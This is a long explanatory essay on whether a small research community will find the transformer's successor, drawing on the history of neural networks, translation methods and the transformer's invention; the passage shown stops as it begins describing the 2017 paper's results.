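# Whether a small research community will find the transformer's successor

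## What the question means

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a better way to translate between languages. Within six years it had spread to chatbots, image generators, robotics and biology, as *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?* (Toews, 2023) recounted. Almost every leading model released in 2026 still has a transformer somewhere inside it, according to the newsletter essay *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (TheSequence, 2026).

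Most AI research now goes into improving transformers. Far fewer people work on replacing them, and it's an open question whether the next advance as big as the transformer will come from them or from the majority. The transformer's own origin doesn't settle this. People can cite it as evidence for small groups or for big companies, because eight people developed it at one of the best-equipped companies in the world. They were also working in a crowded field, and the 2017 paper compares the transformer with five rival translation systems.

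### How an LSTM and a transformer read a sentence

A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the results through many layers of such operations. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, which is the set of operations the network applies, their order, and how information passes between them.

Before the transformer, the leading architecture for language was long short-term memory, or LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017), one of the transformer paper's eight authors, explained how the transformer differs from recurrent networks using the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." An LSTM reads "I", then "arrived", then "at", and after each word it updates a hidden state, a fixed-length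 list of numbers that serves as its memory. The state hₜ depends on the previous state hₜ₋₁ and the current word. Learned controls called gates set how much of the old memory survives each update. By the time the LSTM reaches "river", which shows that the bank is a shore rather than a financial institution, its record of "bank" has been through four more updates. Four updates are manageable, but across a long paragraph the number runs into the hundreds, and the more steps lie between two related words, the harder it is for the network to learn the connection.

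The second drawback, which turned out to matter at least as much, is that the network can't compute the ninth state before it has the eighth. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI training, are fast because they do thousands of small calculations at the same time, and they can't do that when each calculation has to wait for the previous one. Developers can keep the chip busier by processing many sentences at once, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits how many fit when the sequences are long.

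Attention gets around the waiting. For every word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query for "bank" with the key of each word in the sentence, which gives one score per word. It rescales the scores into weights that add up to one, then takes the average of all the values using those weights. If "river" has a high score, the new numbers for "bank" carry a good deal of "river" in them. The whole operation fits on one line:

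Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The example has nine words, so there are 81 scores. None depends on any other, so a GPU can compute them all together.

Attention existed before 2017, mostly as an addition to recurrent networks. The transformer kept the attention and dropped the recurrence, so it gets word order from extra numbers that mark each position. This lets it process a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel during training, when the whole text is already available. When a transformer-based chatbot writes an answer, it still produces one token at a time.

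Because attention compares every word with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so twice as many words require four times as many comparisons. Much of the work on challengers, meaning architectures or methods proposed as replacements, starts from this weakness. State-space models and linear attention both return to a memory of fixed size, which takes less computation but has to compress the whole past into the same space. Hybrid models mix layers of this kind with ordinary attention layers. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes Qwen3-Next, a hybrid that alternates three linear-attention layers with one layer of full attention.

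The transformer's parallel design suited the chips of 2017, and it also suited scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and compute while keeping the design. Compute is the amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens the model reads. The larger model in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 1.9 × 10²¹ for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-4 therefore took about 900,000 times as much compute to train as the 2017 model, with the same basic design.

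### How large an advance has to be

A transformer-quality breakthrough is a new architecture or method whose gain over the dominant one is about as large as the transformer's gain over the LSTM. Researchers measure the size of such gains with the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new technique, using the same amount of compute, C, and measure how well each performs. They then estimate how much compute, C′, the old method would have needed to match the better result. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

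The trouble is that one number may not be enough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and it's easy to see why. Suppose the old method's avoidable error falls with compute as aC^(−α), and the new method's as bC^(−β). Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute the old method uses. When the exponents α and β are the same, the power of C disappears and the gain is constant. When the new method's exponent is larger, the gain keeps growing. With made-up exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by about four. So a method can look like a minor improvement on a small machine and a major one on a large machine, and a researcher who has only the small machine may drop it.

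This also makes the bar for a successor uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) put the transformer's gain at a factor of about 7, with a wide margin of error, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017. A challenger with a gain of 1.5 would fall short of both estimates, but a gain of 10 would be open to argument because it exceeds only the first.

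The comparison also has to be with the best current transformer, because an old baseline can be very misleading. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever larger models appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers. A hybrid that needs far less memory to run may also be worth a lot to the company that runs it, but the gain in training compute doesn't include that benefit.

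### Three sizes of change

The smallest kind of advance is a refinement, which keeps the architecture and changes a component or a setting. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of refinements on a small transformer, including newer ways to mark word positions and to keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

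A new architecture within deep learning is a bigger change, like the move from the LSTM to the transformer. It replaces the network's design but keeps backpropagation, the learning method that compares the output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight a little.

A new learning method would be a larger change still. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, because their weights stay fixed during use. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a forum post, describes research on small, recurrent-style networks that keep learning from their input as it arrives and don't use backpropagation. If something like that worked at scale, it might be comparable to the arrival of deep learning itself. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and treats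 a repeat of each as a separate thing to forecast.

People who doubt that scaling will be enough disagree about how large a change is needed. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that some blame the structure of language models and others blame the way developers train them. Developers can change the training without replacing the structure. Text diffusion models, for example, fill in masked words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, but they typically use a transformer with a different training objective. It is also unclear where one size of change ends and the next begins. Raschka regards Qwen3-Next as a transformer with state-space parts and some other hybrids as state-space models with transformer parts, but he concedes that one could put them all in the same category.

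The size of the change affects who could make it. A new architecture can use most of the chips, software and data deep learning already uses, but a new learning method might have to do without some of them, and would probably need a longer period of unrewarding work before it could compete.

### Small in what sense

The claim that a small group will find the transformer's successor can refer to a team, a research community or an organisation. A team is the people who produce one piece of work. A research community is everyone working on one approach, whoever employs them. An organisation supplies the salaries, chips and engineers.

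If the claim is about teams, it is very likely to come true. AI papers often have only a handful of authors, and a company with thousands of researchers contains many small teams. The prediction would come true even if the small team worked at the world's largest laboratory and its members had spent their entire careers on transformers.

The claim about communities is more interesting because it implies that most of the field is looking in the wrong place. The transformer is an awkward precedent because the size of the community that found it depends on who is counted. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) described attention as an integral part of good translation systems, but noted that in all but a few cases it was used with a recurrent network. The community was therefore large if it included everyone who used attention, but tiny if it included only those trying to use attention alone. Anyone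 who predicts that a small community will find the successor needs to define that community beforehand, since afterwards it's nearly always possible to choose a definition that makes the prediction correct.

The final training run in the 2017 paper took three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, which a well-funded university laboratory could probably have managed. But the whole search took more compute than that. According to the paper's note on contributions, Niki Parmar, one of the eight authors, tuned and evaluated "countless model variants". More importantly, training a model takes vastly more compute today than it did then, so finding a successor and developing it may be jobs for different organisations. A university group could publish the idea and a large company could turn it into a leading model. Whether that counts as a win for the small group depends on whether the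 claim is about finding the successor or developing it.

### Why people stay, and what could move them

Exploration means trying approaches of unknown value, and exploitation means improving the approach that already works. VentureBeat reported that Llion Jones, another of the transformer's authors, argued in an October 2025 talk that AI research now exploits too much. He said that investors want results, rival groups work on nearly identical ideas, and researchers choose safe projects. He recalled that in the years just before the transformer, people kept making small adjustments to recurrent networks, and that this work soon seemed irrelevant.

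Jones has a stake in this because he co-founded Sakana AI, which recruits by promising freedom to explore. His example is also less one-sided than it sounds. Attention began as an add-on to recurrent networks, so some of the work on adjusting those networks produced the component from which the transformer was built.

The pressure Jones describes can be understood through returns, meaning what a researcher or organisation gains in results, credit or money from one more unit of effort. Suppose a year of work on transformers brings a small but nearly certain improvement, while a year on a challenger has a one-in-fifty chance of a tenfold gain. The gamble may well be worth taking for the field as a whole, but the person who takes it will very likely have nothing to show for the year. If returns on transformers fall, the gamble looks better and more people should take it. Jones made the converse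 point, that the technology is so good it has stopped people from looking for something better.

No single kind of evidence can settle whether a small community will find the transformer's successor first. Historical cases show that neglected approaches have won before, and how, but people forget the approaches that were rightly neglected. Mathematical models of how researchers choose what to work on can show that sensible individuals may crowd into one approach, but not that AI researchers are doing so. Counts of papers, jobs and money show where effort goes, but not what it would have found elsewhere. Experiments can measure the gap between a transformer and an existing challenger, though only at the scales someone has paid to test. Studies of workforce and field size cover many sciences, which makes their averages more reliable but their relevance to AI less certain. Forecasts and arguments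 from people in the dispute draw on knowledge that nobody else has, but many of those people have careers or companies that depend on the answer.

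## Neural networks as a minority approach, 1958 to 2012

Neural networks are the obvious precedent for expecting outsiders to replace the transformer. They were mostly a minority interest within AI from the late 1960s until about 2012, then took over one branch of the field after another within a few years.

For much of that time, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and the computer reasons by applying them. Neural network researchers, or connectionists, wanted the machine to adjust numerical weights until its outputs matched a set of examples. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières measured the influence of the two camps in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018). They collected 65,522 publications on symbolic methods and 106,278 on neural networks from Web of Science, and tracked how many from each collection other researchers were citing. Connectionist work was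 ahead in the 1940s and 1950s, symbolic work from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work again from the mid-1990s.

That last date is odd, because Cardon and colleagues also describe 1995 to 2007 as a period when neural network researchers had little institutional support and conferences rejected their papers. The discrepancy probably arises because the curve compares neural networks with symbolic AI, which had collapsed by then, and leaves out the statistical methods that were outperforming neural networks. The search terms also catch any paper that mentions an artificial neural network, so an engineer who used a small one to control a boiler counts as much as someone trying to invent a better one. Citations are therefore a poor measure of how many people were trying to improve neural networks, and membership lists and people's memories are better evidence.

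### The perceptron and the book that criticised it

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron between 1957 and 1961 with substantial funding from the US Navy. He started from a model neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed in 1943, which adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Rosenblatt added a way for the machine to learn the weights. His only hardware version, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors and used electric motors to turn its adjustable resistors as it learned. In July 1958 the New York Times reported an expectation that a finished machine was about a year away and would recognise its surroundings without human training.

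*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) covers three groups from the period: Rosenblatt's, Bernard Widrow's and one at the research institute SRI. All three faced the same unsolved problem, how to train networks with several layers. Olazaran calls this problem the field's "reverse salient", meaning the part of an advancing front that lags and holds back the rest.

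In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical criticism. The best-known example is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, where t is the threshold. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions at once, one for each combination of inputs:

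0 ≤ t,  w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so the sum is also greater than t. The last condition fails, so no choice of weights works. An extra "hidden" layer solves the problem. One hidden unit fires when either input is on, another fires when both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. But researchers had no good general method for training hidden units.

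After Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, funders withdrew, Rosenblatt died in 1971, and the remaining neural network research continued outside AI. In the standard history, the book killed the field. Papert later wrote, in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, that this history gives him a part in a romantic story with fairytale resonances. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, reexamined the proofs and arguments and found that researchers close to the subject could still interpret them in several ways. Olazaran attributes the official verdict that neural networks had to be abandoned to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority structure and system for allocating resources.

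The dates mostly support him. According to James Fleck's figures, cited by Cardon and colleagues, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that the Air Force and ARPA, the US defence research agency, gave out between 1964 and 1974. Symbolic work also led in citations from the mid-1960s. The book came out about five years after money and attention had begun to move, so it can't have started the shift, although it may well have put off people who would otherwise have come back.

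Money doesn't explain everything, because the perceptrons of the 1960s were also weak, and the XOR proof is correct regardless of who funded it. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, argues that one side's technical superiority results from the settling of a controversy and so can't be its cause, but he takes this rule from other sociologists of science before he examines the case. Symbolic AI was also disappointing its sponsors. American funding for machine translation stopped in 1966, the military stopped paying for Stanford's robot Shakey, and in Britain the critical Lighthill report of 1973 helped to end public funding. Symbolic AI had several large laboratories to carry it through the cuts, while neural networks had almost nothing. By the time Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, neural networks were "in disrepute", according to *Neural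 Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM.

### Expert systems and the revival of 1986

Symbolic AI recovered in the 1980s with expert systems. Programmers interviewed specialists, wrote the specialists' knowledge down as a long list of if-then rules, and kept that list separate from the "inference engine" that selected which rule to apply. MYCIN, a system for diagnosing blood infections, had 600 rules. Other expert systems configured computers for customers of the manufacturer DEC or diagnosed faults in locomotives. Enthusiasm for these systems and heavy public funding brought interest in AI to its twentieth-century peak, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM.

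The market for expert systems then collapsed. The systems had grown extremely complicated while their performance stayed narrow, and the companies that sold them also had to sell expensive specialised computers, called LISP machines, just as ordinary PCs were improving. Cheaper computing also helped the neural network minority, long before graphics chips came along. According to Cardon and colleagues, it gave powerful machines to researchers who had been shut out by the symbolic school's hold on large projects.

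The minority had also begun to regroup before its rivals failed. In June 1979 Hinton and James Anderson organised a meeting in La Jolla, California, that led to a group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists. In 1986 the group published two volumes titled *Parallel Distributed Processing*, choosing that name because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. Some of the money came from unlikely places. Slashdot's *The Believers*, a summary of a profile in the Chronicle of Higher Education, recounts a call Hinton received in the 1980s from someone at the System Development Corporation who wanted to fund speculative research that "either won't work" or wouldn't work for a long time.

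The result that revived the field was backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986 as a way to train hidden layers. Suppose a weight w affects a hidden unit's output h, which affects the network's answer y, which determines the error L. The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of the weight on the error:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂w

The sign of the result shows which way to move the weight. This requires units that respond smoothly, because an all-or-nothing threshold doesn't provide that information. A network with a hidden layer could now learn functions like XOR from examples, so the 1969 objection no longer applied.

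But the method wasn't new. Cardon and colleagues list earlier versions by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985. The core of an answer to Minsky and Papert therefore existed a year after their book came out, but it took 16 years to influence AI. Several people found it independently, which suggests that the idea was not especially hard to have, but few researchers seem to have wanted it.

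Applications followed fairly quickly. NETtalk, a network with three layers and 18,000 connections, turned text into spoken phrases. At AT&T's Bell Labs, LeCun trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes, using data from the US Postal Service. A convolutional network scans an image by applying the same small set of weights to each patch. Banks later used his approach to read the amounts on cheques. Although the research community was small, the first commercial success came at a large company with a customer who had thousands of labelled images.

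### Losing to support vector machines

In the 1990s neural networks lost ground again, this time to another method that learned from examples. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap. In the simplest version, where each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, it solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖²  subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

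Here w and b define the boundary, and a smaller w means a wider gap. The problem is convex, meaning its surface is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill will reach the best answer. An SVM can also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a formula for how similar two examples are, and the problem stays convex. A neural network's error surface has many dips, and in the 1990s nobody could prove that training wouldn't end in a bad one.

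SVMs also worked very well on the small datasets of the time, so researchers had good reason to switch to them. One computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues about a visit from LeCun, who said his ten-layer network did the same thing as his hosts' methods. They asked what was new about it. The researcher also said that only five laboratories in the world knew how to get such networks to work, and that his own had tried and failed. It is sensible to keep an existing method when a new one gives the same result and hardly anyone can train it.

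By the mid-2000s neural network researchers were campaigning for their approach. When the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, turned down their papers in 2007, they held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and arranged transport for participants. In a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that if networks keep working without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is at fault. This account may be one-sided, because the study's three interviews were with French researchers who had taken part in the neural network revival. An SVM specialist might attribute less of the resistance to closed minds and more of it to the networks' disappointing results.

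The technical argument that eventually counted in favor of neural networks was that they scale better to large datasets. A standard kernel SVM compares training examples in pairs, which means up to 3.6 billion comparisons for the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST and 1.4 trillion for 1.2 million images. Shortcuts exist, but they give up some of what made the method attractive. The computation needed to show a neural network every example once grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Neural networks did well on MNIST, but this wasn't enough to end support for SVMs.

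### The Canadian programme

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a mostly public funder that had supported Hinton since 1987, when he moved to the University of Toronto. In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its purpose was to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) names eleven early members, including LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

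About 15 people attended the meeting at which the group asked for money, and CIFAR reportedly gave them about $10 million over ten years. That is about $1 million a year, or less than $70,000 per person if membership stayed at 15. It wouldn't have paid for a serious laboratory. Most members presumably had university salaries already, so the money paid for a supply of students and regular contact between people who were otherwise isolated.

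Cardon and colleagues exaggerate when they call CIFAR the group's exclusive source of support in the lean years. The programme didn't exist for the first nine of them, and Hinton also had a professorship and had received money from Canada's science and engineering research council. In the BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*, Hinton recalled that others thought his approach silly, and that he thought the same of theirs. A tenured professor can work on an unpopular approach for decades, but a doctoral student who needs publications can't, so the bad years probably shrank the community mainly by discouraging newcomers.

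The programme looks like a great bargain in hindsight, but Sandusky's account appears on CIFAR's own website, and CIFAR has every reason to present the programme that way. CIFAR has renewed it four times, most recently in 2025, according to its *Learning in Machines & Brains*. To judge the policy of funding small groups of believers, one would also need to know how CIFAR's other long-range programmes turned out.

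### Speech, then images

Speech recognition adopted deep neural networks before computer vision did. The standard speech system used a hidden Markov model to handle the order and timing of sounds, and a Gaussian mixture model to score how well a short slice of audio matched each possible sound. Groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM kept the Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network, and reported the results in a joint paper, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012).

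| Task | Audio used to train the network | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (share of sentences wrong) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Google Voice Input | about 5,870 hours | about 16% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | about 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |

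Except for Bing, the figures are the share of words the system got wrong. The Switchboard result was the most persuasive because anyone could compare methods on that public benchmark. The network did as well there as a combination of older systems trained on nearly seven times as much audio. Some of the other gains were modest, such as the 1.3-point improvement on broadcast news.

Adoption was quick, partly because companies could replace one part of the recogniser and leave the rest alone. The successes began in 2009 on TIMIT, a small speech benchmark, and within three years three of the largest technology companies had working systems and were publishing jointly with the Toronto group.

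The result in computer vision was more dramatic. In 2009 Li Fei-Fei's group published ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the basis for an annual contest with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, which they had trained on two consumer graphics cards. AlexNet's top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

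A researcher who described the announcement to Cardon and colleagues remembered that AlexNet's leading rivals were within a point of each other, and said that about ten years of refinement had become more or less obsolete. The rivals had spent those years designing detectors for edges, corners and changes in contrast, while AlexNet learned its own from the pixels. According to the same account, Li asked LeCun whether the new networks really differed from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answered that they were exactly the same.

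Within six months all three authors were working for Google, according to HITB's *Google's AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks*. Google hired them by buying their year-old company, DNNresearch, in March 2013 (The Logic, *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*). The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) gives the price as $44 million, more than four times what CIFAR reportedly spent on its whole programme in ten years.

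### Persistence or cheap chips?

One reading of this history gives the credit to a small community that kept going. Another is that cheap graphics chips and large labelled datasets decided when neural networks would win, and that any group holding the method at that moment would have come out on top. (This is close to the hardware lottery argument, that the available chips help decide which ideas succeed.)

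The evidence favours chips and data as the explanation for the timing. Hinton and colleagues themselves wrote that two decades earlier neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were adequate for training many-layered networks on large amounts of data. In 2009 a group showed that graphics cards could train a neural network up to 70 times faster, and ImageNet appeared in the same year. After decades of slow progress, neural networks started to displace other methods in speech recognition in 2009 and in computer vision in 2012. The graphics chips came from the video game industry and ImageNet came from computer vision, not from the researchers who had persisted with neural networks. One reader of the forum post *The Perceptron Controversy* commented that running neural networks 20 years early would probably have taken more silicon than anyone could afford.

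The speech paper also weakens the case for crediting the community's inventions. The community had developed pretraining, in which each layer learns patterns in unlabelled data before the whole network trains on the labelled task. On Switchboard, pretraining lowered the error by less than one percentage point. In the Bing experiments, extra unlabelled audio for pretraining raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while the same amount of extra labelled audio raised it to 71.7%.

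The claim that any group would have won is also doubtful, because hardly any group knew how to train a deep network. Other ImageNet teams could download the same images and buy the same graphics cards, but training deep networks was mostly a craft and hard to learn from papers. The Switchboard experiments give an idea of how much this skill mattered. On the same audio, a network with one hidden layer and 45 million weights got 25.7% of the words wrong, and a network of the same size with seven hidden layers got 19.6% wrong. The improvement came from depth and from knowing how to train a deep network, with pretraining accounting for only a small part.

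The disagreement is therefore about how much time researchers saved by persisting with neural networks. If everyone had given up on them in 1995, the published papers would still have existed, and someone with a graphics card would eventually have tried the methods they described. Persistence might have saved two years or fifteen, and a few kinds of evidence could narrow that range.

The most direct test would be to train the networks of 1989 with the data and chips of 2012, and the networks of 2012 with the data and chips of 1989. If the older designs came close to AlexNet when given 2012 resources, little of what the community learned in between was essential, but if they failed badly, the years of unfashionable work contributed to AlexNet's performance.

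At least one group outside the Canadian circle was close to the same result. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won smaller image-recognition contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on graphics cards, so the advance probably didn't depend entirely on Toronto or CIFAR. But his laboratory had also kept working on neural networks when the approach was unpopular, so its success doesn't show that a newcomer could have done the same. A better test would be a laboratory with no background in neural networks that got deep ones working before the 2012 papers explained how. Laboratories that learned afterwards had those papers to follow, so the time they took gives only a minimum for how long a newcomer would have needed without them.

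The most plausible view is that chips and data determined roughly when neural networks could win, and persistence determined who was ready. This is still a good reason to keep minority approaches alive, because nobody in 2004 knew that conditions would change within a decade, and keeping a small group in contact was cheap. It is a much weaker reason to expect any particular one to win. Symbolic AI became a minority approach in the 1990s, and its defenders have been persistent too. According to Cardon and colleagues, everyone in the field admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's enormous attempt to write down common sense as rules, but no one used it. Lenat was about as patient as Hinton, but no new chip or dataset arrived to make his approach work.

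## How methods replaced one another within deep learning

After deep learning became the dominant approach in speech and vision, its own methods began to replace one another. Four of these replacements since 2014 are a closer guide to what might happen to the transformer than the long period when neural networks were out of favor, because the researchers involved already had fast chips, large datasets and colleagues who could train deep networks. The replacements also happened much faster. Most researchers had switched within two or three years of the first serious papers in the quickest cases, and within about seven in the slowest.

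### From phrase tables to neural translation

Before 2014 most translation programs were phrase-based. They learned a huge table of short phrases and their likely translations from millions of sentence pairs, split each new sentence into phrases, and searched for the combination of translations that scored best. Phrase-based systems became dominant soon after 2003 and were still dominant in 2015, according to *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020).

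In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google showed that neural networks could handle the whole task of translation. One LSTM, the encoder, turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list. But a list of fixed length can't hold everything in a long sentence, so Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal let the decoder look back at every source word and weigh how much each one mattered. The transformer later used this mechanism, called attention.

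Neural translation systems' early lead over phrase-based ones was small. BLEU, the usual score for translation, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with human ones. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that perhaps the first neural system to overtake a phrase-based one led by 0.5 BLEU. Only one neural system entered WMT, the field's annual contest, in 2015, according to *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020). The 2016 contest drew 102 systems from 24 institutions, according to an abstract listed by Saarland University. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports first place, sometimes shared, in seven of the eight translation directions the team entered, among systems trained only on the contest's own data.

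Researchers could try neural machine translation without expensive hardware. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) compared neural and phrase-based systems in all 30 directions between six languages, using United Nations documents. The neural system was as good or better in every direction except French to Spanish, and it gained seven to nine BLEU points in many directions involving Chinese. Each network took about eight days to train on one consumer graphics card, plus another eight for directions involving English. By 2017 nearly every entrant at WMT had a neural system, although Johns Hopkins University also entered phrase-based ones.

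Perhaps a few dozen people were working on neural translation in early 2014, but they could draw on a much larger deep learning community. Researchers who had worked on the older phrase-based method also switched to the neural one. Alexandra Birch of the winning Edinburgh team, for example, had helped to write Moses, the standard phrase-based software. The new method could therefore win without waiting for these researchers to retire or lose their jobs. They could see what worked in a public contest and copy it within a year.

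### How the eight authors came together

Translation systems now used LSTMs, which made poor use of the chips they ran on. Jakob Uszkoreit told the venture capital firm a16z that his group at Google ran into this problem about two years before the transformer paper. The group was working on search, where it had at least a thousand times as much text as the translation team, and it found that very crude networks outperformed LSTMs. One kind averaged the numbers for all the words in a text, so it gave the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". But it trained ten or twenty times as fast as an LSTM, and sometimes a hundred times as fast, so it could learn from far more data. Uszkoreit concluded that a replacement for the LSTM had to keep this speed and still let words affect one another.

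In 2016 Jakob Uszkoreit and three colleagues published a model that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the LSTMs of the time with about a tenth as many weights, but it could only compare two sentences, not write one. Few people expected attention alone to be enough for translation, and Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, also doubted it.

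The team formed informally. Noam Shazeer, who already worked on LSTMs at Google, heard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing them with attention and joined in, as he recalled in The Batch's *AI Transformed*. He objected that an LSTM spends nearly all its time fetching weights from memory unless it processes many examples at once. Llion Jones remembered conversations over lunch, scrawls on a whiteboard and no pressure from management, according to VentureBeat. The Japan Times (2023) also begins with a lunch, in 2017, followed by five months of experiments. That date may be right for the final stage of the work, but Uszkoreit's account and the 2016 model place the idea at least a year earlier.

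These are mostly memories from people who went on to found companies and who recruit by promising freedom. The note on contributions in "Attention Is All You Need" is better evidence of who did what. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, which relates the words of a text to one another. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Shazeer contributed the particular form of attention. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, then a 20-year-old intern, rebuilt the software and made the experiments much faster. Uszkoreit doubts that any one person could have been expert in all of this. He thinks a company's incentives suited the project better than a university's would have, and that the company didn't need to be large, but he heads a start-up and so has an interest in that view.

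The transformer's eight inventors were insiders who had spent years on the dominant architecture and knew what frustrated them about it. Kaiser had worked on Google's LSTM translation system, and Shazeer was the first author of the strongest single-model rival in the transformer paper's comparison.

### What they borrowed and what they added

Most of the transformer's parts came from other groups. Attention came from Montreal, self-attention from several papers of 2016 and 2017, and the method for splitting rare words into pieces from Edinburgh. Residual connections came from a four-person team at Microsoft, which had used them in 2015 to train image networks with more than a hundred layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output F(x), so that the next layer receives

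y = x + F(x)

The derivative of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x). Even where F′(x) is close to zero, the 1 lets the training signal pass back to earlier layers. The transformer has 30 connections of this type, one around each attention step and one around each small network that follows attention.

The team also divided the attention scores by √d, where d is the length of each key. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. With keys of length 64, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one word, leaving gradients too small for effective training. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

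The other important addition was to run several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. The standard model has eight. In the team's tests, eight small heads scored 25.8 BLEU, compared with 24.9 for one large head using the same amount of computation.

The design was unusual for how much the team left out. At a 2024 event reported by NVIDIA, Jones recalled that the team had begun removing parts to see how much worse the model would get, and that it got better. The number of operations in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, but this hardly mattered for translation. For n words, each represented by d numbers, an attention layer needs about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd², so with 50 words and d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many.

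### The results in the 2017 paper

"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on English-to-German and English-to-French translation, using data from the 2014 WMT contest. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined to produce the output.

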